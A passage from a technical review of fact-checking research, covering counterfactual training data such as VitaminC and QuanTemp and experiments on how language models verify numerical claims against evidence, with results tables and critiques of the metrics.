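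With these additions, BERT's accuracy on the Symmetric Test Set rose from 58.8 to 68.9 per cent, and its accuracy on FEVER fell by 0.8 points. Adding only the new claims gave 61.0 per cent on the Symmetric Test Set, and adding only the edited evidence gave 67.1. Adding ordinary paraphrases of the claims had almost no effect, so the gain did not come from the amount of extra data. The 58.8 per cent baseline is much lower than the 81 per cent that Schuster and colleagues report for the smaller ALBERT on a test of the same name. The two papers use different models and may use different subsets of the pairs, so only comparisons within each paper are reliable.

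The Symmetric Test Set suits this method especially well because claims and evidence follow the same pattern in both. On two other sets of difficult claims, the gains were 2.1 and 3.4 points. On one of them, *Fool Me Twice*, the older technique of training alongside a claim-only model worked better than training on the new examples.

The main evidence against the method comes from Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 SNLI examples that Kaushik and colleagues had produced and tested it on MNLI, whose texts come from different sources. It did no better than RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals did give better results than using the originals alone, but adding new examples would have helped as much.

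One test adds the words "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the meaning. The model trained with edits did worse on this test than the one trained on the 1,700 originals alone. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened a link between negation and contradiction that was already in the data. They also found that the edited set was less varied, with about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences against 60,200 in the ordinary set. If editing an example takes as long as writing a new one, they see no reason to collect edits as training data, though they still consider them valuable for testing.

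Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how edits can make a model worse. Suppose a hypothesis states that two children are eating something, and an annotator reverses the label by changing "eating" to "drinking". Every other word, including "two", now occurs once with each label. A model can learn from such pairs to use the verb but not the number, so it may miss an edit that changes "two" to "three".

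They also give a simple mathematical version. Let q be the share of the useful signal that lies in the features that annotators edit. The remaining share, 1 − q, lies in features that would also help predict the label but that nobody edits. In a linear model with equally strong useful and misleading signals, training with the edited examples gives a larger error than training without them if

q < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.77

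Under these assumptions, edits that cover three-quarters of what matters would still do more harm than good. Real networks are not linear and start with pre-trained knowledge, so the exact threshold may not hold for VitaminC. Joshi and He's experiments still show a similar effect. They trained RoBERTa models on 1,400 SNLI examples each, half of them originals and half edits of one kind, such as inserted words, and tested them on edits that changed a number or quantity word. A model trained on 1,400 ordinary examples scored 74.4 per cent, while those trained on other kinds of edit scored between 66.3 and 71.3 per cent.

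Training on replaced words did help on BoolQ, the set of yes/no questions, where it improved accuracy on changed quantities from 61.0 to 70.8 per cent. Using more kinds of edit with the same number of examples also improved the SNLI models' accuracy on MNLI. But beyond about 2,000 examples, ordinary SNLI data gave better results on MNLI than edited data, which is consistent with annotators repeating the same kinds of change.

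Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Kaushik and colleagues and Lee and colleagues saw their largest gains on tests where the evidence changes and the claim stays the same. Huang and colleagues measured general accuracy on new kinds of text. The VitaminC results agree with theirs on this point, since adding VitaminC to MNLI improved MNLI accuracy by only 0.1 points. Training on edits seems to make a model more responsive to the evidence without making it much better at inference in general.

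VitaminC partly avoids the problem of repetitive edits, since Wikipedia's editors made the real changes for their own reasons. The cost argument is also weaker, because the edits were free, though people still had to select them and write the claims.

Later researchers have mostly tried to make the edits more varied or to produce them automatically. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, argue that minimal edits are too simple, and generate looser rewrites of film reviews. In some settings, these rewrites improved sentiment classifiers more than edits made by hand. *EXPLAIN, EDIT, GENERATE* (2023) automatically edits evidence for claims that depend on several passages, and *Mining the Explainability and Generalization* (2024) uses similar edits to train a language model for fact-checking. Yang, Hwang and So (2024), in *Relation-based Counterfactual Data Augmentation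 and Contrastive Learning for Robustifying Natural Language Inference*, combine edited examples with a training objective that compares examples, and report gains on edited and ordinary inference data.

A model's reliance on phrase cues can also be reduced without edited data. The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a method that subtracts the output of a claim-only model from that of a model that reads both the claim and the evidence. The subtraction happens when the model gives its verdict, so it requires no new training examples. On claims without phrase cues, the method was at least 5.85 points more accurate than *CrossAug*.

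### Later verifiers trained on VitaminC

Schuster and colleagues were the first to use their trained classifier to evaluate other models' writing. They trained BART, a network that rewrites text, to read a Wikipedia edit and write a claim expressing the new fact. According to the classifier, BART succeeded 86 per cent of the time. Human raters scored how well the new sentence supported each claim, giving BART's claims an average of 74 out of 100 and claims written by people 76. One of the claims GPT-3 wrote from the German edit mentioned 20 deaths, which the sentence does not report, and the classifier labelled it "not enough information".

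In *AlignScore*, Zha, Yang and colleagues (2023) built a more general tool for measuring how well a generated text agrees with its source. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 4.7 million examples from 15 datasets, covering tasks such as inference, question answering and paraphrase. About 371,000 of the examples, or 8 per cent, came from VitaminC and kept its three verdicts.

Because sources such as news articles are often too long for RoBERTa, AlignScore divides the source into chunks o₁, o₂, … of about 350 word pieces each, and the generated text into sentences l₁, l₂, …. It then calculates

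score = meanⱼ maxᵢ p(supports | oᵢ, lⱼ)

For each sentence, it keeps the score from the best-supporting chunk, then averages these scores. If one sentence of a four-sentence summary has no support and the others have full support, the score is about 0.75.

The larger version had an average AUC of 88.6 on six datasets of summaries, compared with 84.6 for the best earlier method. Zha and colleagues tested the tool on 22 datasets, 19 of which were not used in training, so it appears to work on unfamiliar material. However, VitaminC made up so little of the training mixture that the result is weak evidence for revision pairs in particular.

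AlignScore is also used in commercial software. NVIDIA's *AlignScore Integration* describes it as a fact-checking option in NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safety checks to chatbots. The check takes about 45 milliseconds when the model is already in memory, much less time than asking a language model to check its own answer would take. Small classifiers are therefore still useful alongside large language models such as those that Aarnes and Setty fine-tuned on VitaminC's numerical revisions.

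## Changing the number in the claim

Anyone can test how a model handles numbers without a Wikipedia edit by replacing the number in a true claim with a wrong one and leaving the evidence alone. A program can make thousands of these edits. It can also rewrite a number without making the claim false, for instance by spelling it out in words. A model that compares quantities should reject the claims with wrong numbers and accept the ones where the number is only written differently.

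### What comparing two quantities takes

The model first has to find the number in the evidence that measures the same thing as the number in the claim. *QuanTemp* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a claim that US families making $86,000 would see an average tax increase of $794 under a Republican plan. The evidence contains matching numbers, an increase of $794 and incomes of up to $86,100, but only for 8 million of nearly 122 million households, so the claim is false.

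*EQUATE* (Ravichander, Naik and colleagues, 2019) defines a quantity as a number with a unit and an optional approximator, such as "about". The program described in *CQE* (Almasian, Kazakova and colleagues, 2023) also extracts what the quantity measures and whether it is rising or falling. The prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) requires a model to copy the values from the text and report the period and any conversion for each numerical comparison.

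Next, the model has to recognise that "3.5%" and "three point five percent" are the same value, and convert the units if they differ. It can then treat the claim as a set of acceptable values and check whether the value x from the evidence is among them:

| Wording of the claim | Acceptable values |
|---|---|
| more than 400 | x > 400 |
| between 20 and 30 per cent | 20 ≤ x ≤ 30 |
| 3.5 per cent, rounded to one decimal | 3.45 ≤ x < 3.55 |
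| about 1,000 | 1,000(1 − τ) ≤ x ≤ 1,000(1 + τ) |

The tolerance τ is a convention, and models do not always apply the same one as the people testing them. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) used Llama 3.3 to check claims against tables, and the model rejected claims over any rounding until it was told to allow minor differences. Rounding can also hide real errors. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) altered figures in company accounts and asked models to find the inconsistencies. One model found all of them in the unrounded accounts but only 79 per cent after realistic rounding.

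Ravichander and colleagues built a program that carries out such steps explicitly. It extracts the quantities, finds the compatible ones, combines them by arithmetic if needed and then decides. It beat the best neural model of the time by 24.2 per cent on tests of numerical reasoning, but did 8.1 per cent worse where the language was the source of difficulty. The nine published models they tested did no better on average than always giving the most common label.

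Word matching can replace most of these steps when the claim and the evidence write a number the same way. For example, a rule could answer "true" if the claim's digits occur in the evidence and "false" otherwise. Given evidence of "3.5 percent", it would accept a claim of 3.5% and reject a claim of 6% without comparing the size of the numbers. The rule fails when a true claim uses words or a range, because it finds no matching digits in the evidence. It also fails on the tax claim, where the digits match but the claim and the evidence refer to different households.

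### QuanTemp and the six edits

V and colleagues collected 15,514 claims containing numbers or dates from 45 fact-checking organisations. The fact-checkers rated 58 per cent false, 19 per cent true and 23 per cent "conflicting", meaning partly right. Nearly half the claims concern statistics, such as Ohio's unemployment rate, and the rest concern dates, ranges or comparisons. The best system in 2024 reached an F1 score of 58.3, averaged over the three labels, with evidence from a web search. GPT-3.5, prompted with a few examples, reached 47.0. The organisers of an annual fact-checking competition still describe numerical claims as harder for language models than other claims, in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026).

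Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, used QuanTemp to test what happens when the number changes. They dropped the "conflicting" claims and removed summaries from the evidence, so that a model could not simply read the verdict there. This left 260 true claims and 604 false ones. They then edited the numbers in six ways and checked the results by hand. Applied to a correct figure of $30,000, or of 4% in the last row, their rules give edits like these:

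| Edit | Still true | Made false |
|---|---|---|
| Words | thirty thousand dollars | thirty-three thousand dollars |
| Approximation | about $30,000 | about $45,000 |
| Range | between $27,000 and $33,000 | between $40,000 and $50,000 |
| Random number | – | $71,482 |
| Mask | – | $###### |
| Minus sign | – | -4% |

The main results cover eight language models, some tested both with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for six of these set-ups, prompted with instructions only. The correct answer is "false" in every column except the first.

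| Model | Unedited true claims | Approximation | Range | Random | Words | Minus sign | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 87 | 88 | 82 | 91 | 69 | 63 | 11 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 86 | 89 | 88 | 88 | 78 | 34 | 12 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85 | 68 | 75 | 79 | 57 | 25 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 89 | 91 | 91 | 73 | 47 | 19 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76 | 94 | 92 | 89 | 86 | 33 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83 | 95 | 93 | 97 | 84 | 55 | 26 |

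Apart from GPT-4o mini, the models rejected most false approximations, ranges and random numbers. They did worse on false numbers written in words, probably because these were only 10 per cent above the correct ones, whereas the false approximations were off by 40 or 50 per cent before rounding. The use of words was probably not the cause, since GPT-4o accepted 80 per cent of true claims whether the number was in digits or in words. In one case, Gemini compared a claim of $330,000 with evidence of $300,000 and dismissed the gap as a minor discrepancy, as a human reader might.

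Longer reasoning did not lead to correct answers on the difficult claims. In thinking mode, Qwen3-32B wrote about twice as much when it got an edited claim wrong as when it got one right. On a claim about 34,000 veterans, it wrote nearly 7,000 tokens and repeated the evidence's figure of 23,000 198 times. Aarnes and Setty call this overthinking, but hard claims may cause both the long reasoning and the errors.

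### A lean towards "false"

A model that answered "false" to everything would score 100 per cent on every edit in that table. The digit-matching rule would too, provided the wrong number did not appear elsewhere in the evidence. The scores therefore mean little without the results for claims that remain true after the edit.

One of the *NumPert* prompts adds six short examples, one for each edit, such as a claim that Saturn has 789 moons beside evidence of 274. The answer to all six is "false". With this prompt, Qwen3-32B without thinking improved from 80 to 89 per cent on false ranges, from 43 to 76 on minus signs and from 16 to 68 on masks. But its accuracy fell from 62 to 44 per cent on ranges that contained the correct number and from 74 to 59 on true approximations. Aarnes and Setty suggest that the examples confused the models. A simpler explanation is that six "false" answers in a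 row made another one more likely.

Panda found an extreme version of this problem in company accounts. When the prompt listed the relationships to check, nine of 14 complete model runs reported errors in 95 to 100 per cent of the accounts that had none. A model that flags almost every account will catch nearly every real error, but its warnings don't help anyone tell which accounts contain errors.

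### Training on edited claims

In 2026, Aarnes and Setty asked whether training could fix the failures. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on QuanTemp claims and tested it on 264 true and 615 false claims, along with edited versions. The model trained only on unedited claims got 96 per cent of the true originals right, but only 89 of the 1,029 claims with a wrong number (8.7 per cent). Before any fine-tuning, it got 63 per cent of the claims with a wrong number right.

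Fine-tuning had taught the model to judge these claims by something other than the number. The evidence may have made this possible, because it comes from the fact-checkers' own articles, which could reveal what they thought of the original claim even without a summary.

Training on equal numbers of unedited and edited claims raised the score on false numbers to 97.7 per cent. This gain could reflect better comparison of numbers or a greater tendency to answer "false". To distinguish the two, the next table uses only the three edits that have both a true and a false version, which cover 545 true and 545 false edited claims. The first column is an average weighted by the number of claims for each edit, and the last column is the mean of the other two.

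| Model | Number made false | Number still right | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, not fine-tuned | 78 | 85 | 81 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on unedited claims | 8 | 96 | 52 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on random numbers | 88 | 59 | 73 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on all six edits | 96 | 91 | 94 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained on all six edits | 80 | 87 | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 90 | 74 | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, prompted | 90 | 80 | 85 |

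The model trained on unedited claims scores close to the 50 per cent that a model would get by ignoring the number. The one trained on random numbers as well as unedited claims scores well in the first column, but it accepted only 18 per cent of the ranges that contained the correct number. It had apparently learned to reject any number that was not in the evidence. However, it accepted 95 per cent of correct numbers written in words, so it was not just matching digits.

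Training on all six edits avoided most of this. The model accepted 91 per cent of the claims whose number was still right. This was more than it accepted before fine-tuning, but less than the 96 per cent it accepted after training on unedited claims. The improvement therefore cannot come only from answering "false" more often.

Changing the weights was important too. Aarnes and Setty tried "soft prompts", which leave the weights unchanged and put 20 trained vectors in front of the input. After training on the same edits, this version rejected only 36 per cent of the false numbers.

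### How large is the gap to stronger models?

Aarnes and Setty report that GPT-5.4 Pro averaged 74 per cent on false numbers, 24 points below the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and 14 points below the fine-tuned version with 0.6 billion parameters. Two of the six edits account for most of the difference. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 17 per cent on masked numbers and 39 per cent on minus signs, but it scored between 86 and 93 per cent on the other four edits.

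When each edit is weighted by its number of claims, GPT-5.4 Pro averages about 87 per cent excluding the mask edits and 90 per cent excluding the minus-sign edits too. On the four remaining edits, the fine-tuned 8B model averages 97 per cent, so its lead over GPT-5.4 Pro shrinks from 24 points to seven. The 0.6B model averages about 84 per cent, behind GPT-5.4 Pro.

The low score on masks depends on counting claims with hidden numbers as false. In one example, the claim is that state offices bought "more than $#########" worth of vehicles. Gemini found "more than $11 million" in the evidence, treated the symbols as a placeholder for that amount and answered "true". Aarnes and Setty count this as an error because the number that would make the claim true is missing.

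That label makes practical sense, because a fact-checker should not confirm a claim with a missing figure, and "false" is the cautious choice when the only other option is "true". But nothing in the evidence contradicts the claim, so the natural verdict under FEVER's three labels would be "not enough information". Schuster and colleagues wanted the same verdict when they hid the deciding number in the evidence, and Panda uses it when an altered figure does not appear in the accounts the model receives. Even "true" could be defended, since the mask has as many symbols as the original number had characters and is therefore consistent with the evidence.

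"Not enough information" seems the best of the three answers. GPT-5.4 Pro's 17 per cent shows that it usually fills a gap in a claim instead of pointing it out. That is a weakness in a fact-checking tool, but not a failure to compare two numbers, because the claim contains only one of them.

The fine-tuned model could also get its perfect score on masks without making a comparison. Every masked claim in its training data was false, so the "#" symbol was enough to identify a false claim, much as "did not" is in FEVER. A version trained on the other five edits scored 13 per cent on masks and at least 95 on everything else. A version trained with masks as the only edit scored 100 per cent on masks and between 18 and 39 on the others.

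The label "false" is easier to defend when the change is an added minus sign, since inflation of -2.9% is very different from inflation of 2.9%. But models often took the sign for a stray hyphen, which is reasonable when the quantity cannot be negative, as with an unemployment rate. The test also has only 52 minus-sign claims, so GPT-5.4 Pro's 39 per cent could easily be off by ten points or more.

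GPT-5, tested a year earlier on nearly the same claims, scored 20 per cent on masks, 33 on minus signs and between 86 and 94 on the rest. GPT-5.4 Pro's results are almost identical. The remaining errors may come from disagreements about labels, or from evidence that does not fully support the claims, since a stronger model should have made fewer errors if the cause were weak arithmetic. Both models also rejected more than a fifth of the unedited true claims.

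*SciTrue* (2026) reports results for newer models, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on paired scientific claims. The best setting reached a pair accuracy of 93.5 per cent, but the decisive step was a "pair prior", which uses the fact that the claims come in pairs. A system that checks one claim at a time cannot use this prior, so the figure is weak evidence of how these models would handle the six edits.

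### Spanish claims

To test whether the training carries over to another language, Aarnes and Setty ran the fine-tuned model on Spanish claims from the 2025 CheckThat! competition. The model had seen no Spanish examples in fine-tuning. Only 200 of the 2,633 claims were true, so a model could score over 90 per cent by always answering "false". Overall accuracy, including on the edited versions, rose only from 96.4 to 97.4 per cent.

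The gain in Spanish was much larger on true claims made false by changing a number, where fine-tuning raised accuracy from 74 to 97 per cent. For minus-sign edits alone, accuracy rose from 35 to 100 per cent. On claims that stayed true after the edit, it rose only from 79 to just under 80 per cent.

The starting figure of 74 per cent is unreliable, however. Before fine-tuning, the model gave a usable verdict on only 175 of the 717 claims made false, and the score leaves out the others. Counting those as errors lowers the score to 18 per cent. The fine-tuned model always gave a usable verdict, so some of the improvement may come from learning the answer format.

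On a second English dataset, AVeriTeC, the main benefit of fine-tuning was that the model always gave a usable verdict. Before fine-tuning, it had failed to give one on 281 of 750 items. On the items that both versions answered, their accuracy did not differ significantly.

### Small and large changes

If the fine-tuned model compares quantities, it should be able to reject a number that is only slightly wrong. Aarnes and Setty therefore grouped 3,794 edited English claims by how far the new number was from the original. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the share of the original model's errors that fine-tuning removed.

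| Size of change | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2 | 96.1 | 5.9 | 60% |
| Up to 10% | 88.0 | 95.5 | 7.5 | 62% |
| 10–25% | 90.1 | 98.6 | 8.4 | 85% |
| 25–50% | 94.1 | 99.4 | 5.3 | 90% |
| 50–100% | 94.1 | 98.8 | 4.8 | 80% |
| Over 100% | 96.7 | 99.6 | 2.9 | 88% |

Aarnes and Setty emphasise that accuracy rose most for changes of up to 25 per cent. They argue that a model that had only learned to spot signs of editing would improve equally on changes of every size, or most on the most obvious edits. But accuracy on changes over 100 per cent was already 96.7 per cent before fine-tuning, so it could rise by at most 3.3 points. Fine-tuning removed 88 per cent of the errors on those changes, compared with 62 per cent on the smallest ones. By this measure the smallest changes benefited less, which considerably weakens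 the argument.

Accuracy of 95.5 per cent on the smallest changes is still high, and a model would struggle to reach it by looking only for implausible numbers. But nearly all the claims with a changed value are false, many of them because the original claim was already false, so a tendency to answer "false" helps here too. The edits also always put a false number some distance from the one in the evidence, so a model can do well by checking whether the two are close. That check is not enough for a bounded claim such as "more than 400 cases", and the same fine-tuned model did worse than the original Qwen3-8B when Aarnes and Setty tested both on VitaminC.

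## Changing the number in the evidence

When an edit changes the number in the evidence, the claim stays the same. In VitaminC, the claim often states a limit that appears in neither version of the evidence. Schuster and colleagues tested a few such items on GPT-3 in 2021. They had only a small quota of queries and describe the results as exploratory.

### GPT-3 and the population of Beaverton

One version of a Wikipedia sentence gives the population of Beaverton, Oregon, as 91,757, and another gives it as 86,205. GPT-3 judged two opposite claims against each version and could answer "true", "false" or "neither":

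| | 91,757 people | 86,205 people |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 90,000 people live in Beaverton. | false (correct) | false (wrong) |
| More than 90,000 people live in Beaverton. | true (correct) | neither (wrong) |

GPT-3 got half of these answers right, but its pair accuracy is zero because it judged neither claim correctly against both versions. Its flip rate is 50 per cent because it changed its verdict on "more than 90,000", though the new verdict was wrong.

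Schuster and colleagues then altered the items by hand. The evidence sentence also mentioned a census figure of 76,129, which might have confused GPT-3, but the model still rejected "less than 90,000" after they removed that figure. When the evidence gave a population of 86,205, GPT-3 answered "neither" to the claim that approximately 86k people live in Beaverton. It accepted only a claim that repeated 86,205 exactly.

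GPT-3 did no better on the German case counts. It answered "neither" to the claim of "more than 400 cases" when the evidence gave 444 cases and again when it gave fewer than 349. It also answered "neither" to a claim that the COVID-19 outbreak was identified before December, although the evidence dated it to 17 November. The ALBERT classifiers trained on VitaminC judged all of these items correctly.

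The prompt may have caused some of the mistakes. Two of its six solved examples contained the words "less than", and the answer to both was "False". GPT-3 answered "False" to "less than 90,000" all three times, regardless of the evidence. It may have been following the pattern in the examples rather than failing to compare the numbers. But another example did show the comparison it needed: a Manchester population of 545,500 supported a claim of more than 540,000.

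### Selecting the number pairs

In 2026, Aarnes and Setty ran a much larger test on the 11,887 items and 5,227 contrastive pairs mentioned earlier, which come from 3,701 revisions. They required a changed number in the evidence and used a program to check that the claim contained a quantity, such as a count, a percentage or a sum of money. Dates did not count as quantities, so a claim whose only number was a birth year would be excluded.

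The two sentences in a pair can differ by more than a number, although Aarnes and Setty describe the number as the only difference. Their filters accept a revision if a number changes, whatever else the editor changed. The Prius edit, for example, also changed the month and added the word "delivered". These other changes may affect the verdict in some pairs.

They tested four versions of Qwen3-8B: the original model, the version from the previous section (trained on QuanTemp claims and the six kinds of edit to them), one trained on VitaminC revisions, and one trained on both datasets. All four received the same instructions and had to answer "true" or "false" in a fixed format. The table gives percentages, and its last two columns are shares of pairs.

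| Model | Items correct | Pairs correct | Supporting version wrongly refuted | Refuting version wrongly confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 91.0 | 84.3 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| Trained on edited claims | 78.4 | 54.5 | 15.0 | 31.5 |
| Trained on revisions | 98.1 | 96.6 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Trained on both | 98.3 | 97.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Training on edited claims made the model much better at rejecting wrong numbers in claims but lowered its pair accuracy on the revisions by 30 points. To rule out a software fault, Aarnes and Setty reran the model on QuanTemp with the code for the VitaminC test. Its accuracy was 97.47 per cent, almost the same as the original 97.52.

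### Close to the limit or above it?

The claim-trained model made twice as many wrong confirmations as wrong refutations. Using the formula for pair accuracy, one can also work out how often it made both mistakes on the same pair:

e_B = 15.0 + 31.5 + 54.45 − 100 ≈ 1 per cent

Out of 100 pairs, the model got both versions right in about 54 and both wrong in about one. It answered "true" to both versions in about 31 pairs and "false" to both in about 14. A general tendency to answer "false", which could have helped it on the edited claims, would have made "false" to both more common than "true" to both.

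To find the cause, Aarnes and Setty looked at 1,426 pairs that the claim-trained model failed and the original model passed. In one pair, the claim-trained model confirmed that a film had "grossed more than $25 million" from evidence of $24.9 million. They conclude that the model checks whether two quantities are approximately equal, when it should check the inequality in the claim.

For a claim of "more than z" and a figure x in the evidence, the correct test is

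x > z

but the model seems to use something closer to

|x − z| ≤ τz

where τ is the largest relative difference it tolerates. The film's $24.9 million is only 0.4 per cent below the limit, so it passes the second test for almost any τ.

This rule can produce both kinds of error. If τ is 10 per cent, the model would confirm "more than 5 million" for both Prius sales figures, 4.7 million and 5.264 million, because both are within about 6 per cent of the limit of 5 million. It would reject "more than 400" for both German figures, 349 and 444, because they are 13 and 11 per cent away from 400. The limit has to lie between the old and new figures, so a small edit leaves both close to it. If many edits are small, that would explain why wrong confirmations are more common.

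Judging a claim by how close its number was to the number in the evidence worked well on the edited claims in the training data, because their false numbers were some distance from the evidence. In one published example, a model that ignores the word "over" gets the expected label. The original claim is that "over 30 million" people filed for something, and the version edited to "over 10–15 million" is labeled false. Read literally, the edited claim is still true, since 30 million is over 15 million. It would also count as supported under the FEVER convention, by which evidence of five Academy Awards supports a claim of three.

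The closeness rule cannot explain all of the model's results, however. If τ were 12 per cent, the model would pass the German pair for "more than 400", because 444 is within 12 per cent of 400 and 349 is not. But it would get both verdicts wrong for "fewer than 400", because the rule ignores the direction of the inequality. When the test includes both opposite claims, every lucky pass comes with a pair in which both verdicts are wrong. Only about one pair in 100 was entirely wrong, so luck accounts for few of the 54 that were right. In most of those, the model must have compared the numbers in the right direction or matched a number that the claim had copied.

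Aarnes and Setty's explanation is plausible and fits the imbalance in the errors, but they do not report how many of the 1,426 pairs match it. Those pairs are also not all the ones that only the claim-trained model failed, since the difference in pair accuracy means there must be at least 1,558. The share of failures that the explanation covers is therefore unknown.

### Can a better prompt fix it?

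If the model is applying the wrong rule, an instruction might correct it. Aarnes and Setty tried three other prompts on the claim-trained model, with these results in per cent:

| Prompt | Pairs correct | Wrongly refuted | Wrongly confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.5 | 15.0 | 31.5 |
| Step-by-step comparison | 46.2 | 10.7 | 44.2 |
| Examples of false claims | 53.7 | 24.2 | 23.2 |
| Warning about limits | 69.2 | 12.1 | 19.5 |

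The step-by-step prompt told the model to extract the quantities, convert them to the same form and compare them. It made the results worse, raising wrong confirmations to 44 per cent.

The next prompt added short examples of false claims, such as a claim that the Eiffel Tower is 351 metres tall, paired with evidence that it is 330 metres tall. Pair accuracy hardly changed, but wrong confirmations fell by eight points and wrong refutations rose by nine. The examples probably made the model more likely to answer "false" without making it better at comparing claims with evidence. A similar prompt had the same effect on Qwen3-32B in *NumPert*.

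Aarnes and Setty wrote the last prompt for this failure. It explains that a claim with a limit holds only if the number in the evidence satisfies the comparison, and that being close is not enough. They used invented figures as examples and chose the prompt using VitaminC's development set, so no test item influenced it. The prompt raised pair accuracy by 15 points, about half of what the model had lost through training on edited claims.

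Under every prompt, the claim-trained model wrote only about 15 characters, just enough for the required label, so it never wrote out the steps that the step-by-step prompt asked for. Fine-tuning apparently taught it to answer immediately, and an instruction could change its answer but could not make it work through the comparison first.

### Training on the revisions themselves

Fine-tuning on revisions worked far better than any of the prompts. Aarnes and Setty drew 16,000 items, about as many as in the QuanTemp training set, from the 77,568 available in VitaminC's training portion. They sampled whole revisions to keep the pairs together, and almost exactly half of the items were true.

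The corrected deduplication rule kept 15,952 of the 16,000 items. Under the old rule, each claim would have appeared with only one verdict, so the model could have learned to judge claims by their wording again. The correction affected only 234 items in the QuanTemp training set, where repeated claims are usually real duplicates.

The revision-trained model got both verdicts right in 96.6 per cent of pairs, and its wrong confirmations fell to 2.5 per cent. Like the claim-trained model, it gives only a verdict, so a model can learn to handle limits without writing out its reasoning.

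It did much worse on QuanTemp. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the three fine-tuned models on 6,175 original and edited QuanTemp claims. The middle columns include claims that were false before the edit.

| Training data | All claims | Unedited | Value kept | Value changed | Number masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited claims | 97.5 | 96.1 | 95.0 | 98.8 | 100 |
| Revisions | 80.9 | 79.3 | 72.7 | 92.3 | 57.9 |
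| Both | 98.2 | 96.4 | 96.5 | 99.5 | 100 |

About 87 per cent of these claims are false, so a model that always answered "false" would score higher than the revision-trained model's 80.9 per cent. The F1 score averaged over true and false claims is more informative, and it was 69.8 for the revision-trained model and 94.6 for the claim-trained one.

Aarnes and Setty conclude that handling changes to the claim and handling changes to the evidence are separate skills, and that training a model on one does not teach it the other. But the revision-trained model got only 79 per cent of unedited claims right, while the original Qwen3-8B got about 92 per cent of those it answered. At least some of the loss must therefore come from something other than the edits.

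The length of the evidence is one likely cause. VitaminC's evidence is a single sentence, whereas QuanTemp's passages have a median length of 535 words. A model trained only on single sentences may have trouble finding the relevant number in an article.

The difference in length may also have hurt the claim-trained model on VitaminC. If so, part of its 30-point loss comes from the unfamiliar, shorter evidence, and the part due to numbers is smaller than it appears. Aarnes and Setty argue that this difference makes their estimate of the model's deficit conservative, but it seems more likely to make the estimate too high.

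The version trained only on unedited QuanTemp claims would be a useful control, but it was not tested on the pairs. If it lost just as much, the edits would not be the cause. Still, the warning about limits partly worked, which suggests that at least some of the loss comes from a faulty comparison.

Training on both datasets (34,567 examples in total) avoided the trade-off. The joint model beat each specialist on that specialist's own test, by 0.6 points in pair accuracy on VitaminC and 0.7 points in accuracy on QuanTemp. These differences are statistically significant but small, and each model was trained only once. The joint model was also trained on about twice as many examples as each specialist. More importantly, one 8-billion-parameter model can do well on both kinds of edit.

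### Unusable answers

In the VitaminC test, Aarnes and Setty count an answer in the wrong format as an error, but they exclude such answers from their main tests on edited claims. The rule affects only the original Qwen3-8B, which gave 704 unusable answers, while the fine-tuned models gave none.

Those 704 answers make up nearly two-thirds of the original model's roughly 1,075 errors. Excluding them raises its accuracy from 91.0 to 96.7 per cent and shrinks the revision-trained model's lead from seven points to about one and a half. Most of the apparent improvement therefore comes from the revision-trained model always giving a usable answer. The claim-trained model's deficit grows from 13 points to 18.

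Aarnes and Setty don't report pair accuracy for usable answers alone, but we can estimate it from the limits on pair accuracy. If the original model also got 96.7 per cent of items right in the pairs where both its answers were usable, its pair accuracy there would be at least 2 × 96.7 − 100, or about 93 per cent. That is much closer to the revision-trained model's 96.6 per cent than the published 84.3 per cent is.

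The original model's rates of wrong refutations and wrong confirmations are almost equal, at 8.8 and 8.4 per cent. Both figures include the unusable answers, so they are only weak evidence that the model has no bias towards either verdict.

An unusable answer should count as an error if the aim is to judge a model for use in a fact-checking system, which needs a verdict for every claim. But a formatting mistake is little evidence of whether a model can compare 349 with 400. Some of the unusable answers may also have contained a readable verdict. When Aarnes and Setty tested the original model on QuanTemp with the examples of false claims, their software rejected 3,599 answers, and 97 per cent of those contained a valid label within a longer text.

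The original model writes several hundred tokens of reasoning before it answers, while the fine-tuned models answer immediately. Part of its lead over the claim-trained model may come from this extra computation. The comparison shows how the models perform as people would use them, but it does not isolate how fine-tuning affected the model's ability to compare numbers.

Errors in VitaminC's labels could matter when the remaining differences are this small. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, had four language models label 160 VitaminC items. The models' combined label differed from the original on 28. Two of the researchers then checked those 28 without seeing either label and decided that the original was wrong in 13 cases, or 8.1 per cent of the sample. They estimate that at least 4.4 per cent of the labels in the full dataset are wrong.

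If the number pairs had that many wrong labels, even a perfect reader would score below 96 per cent. But Qwen3-8B, without fine-tuning on VitaminC, agreed with the labels on 96.7 per cent of the items it answered. The labels for numerical claims are therefore probably more reliable than those in the mixed sample that Nahum and colleagues checked. Still, a few wrong labels could account for much of the difference between 96.7 and 98.1 per cent.

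### What is known about stronger models

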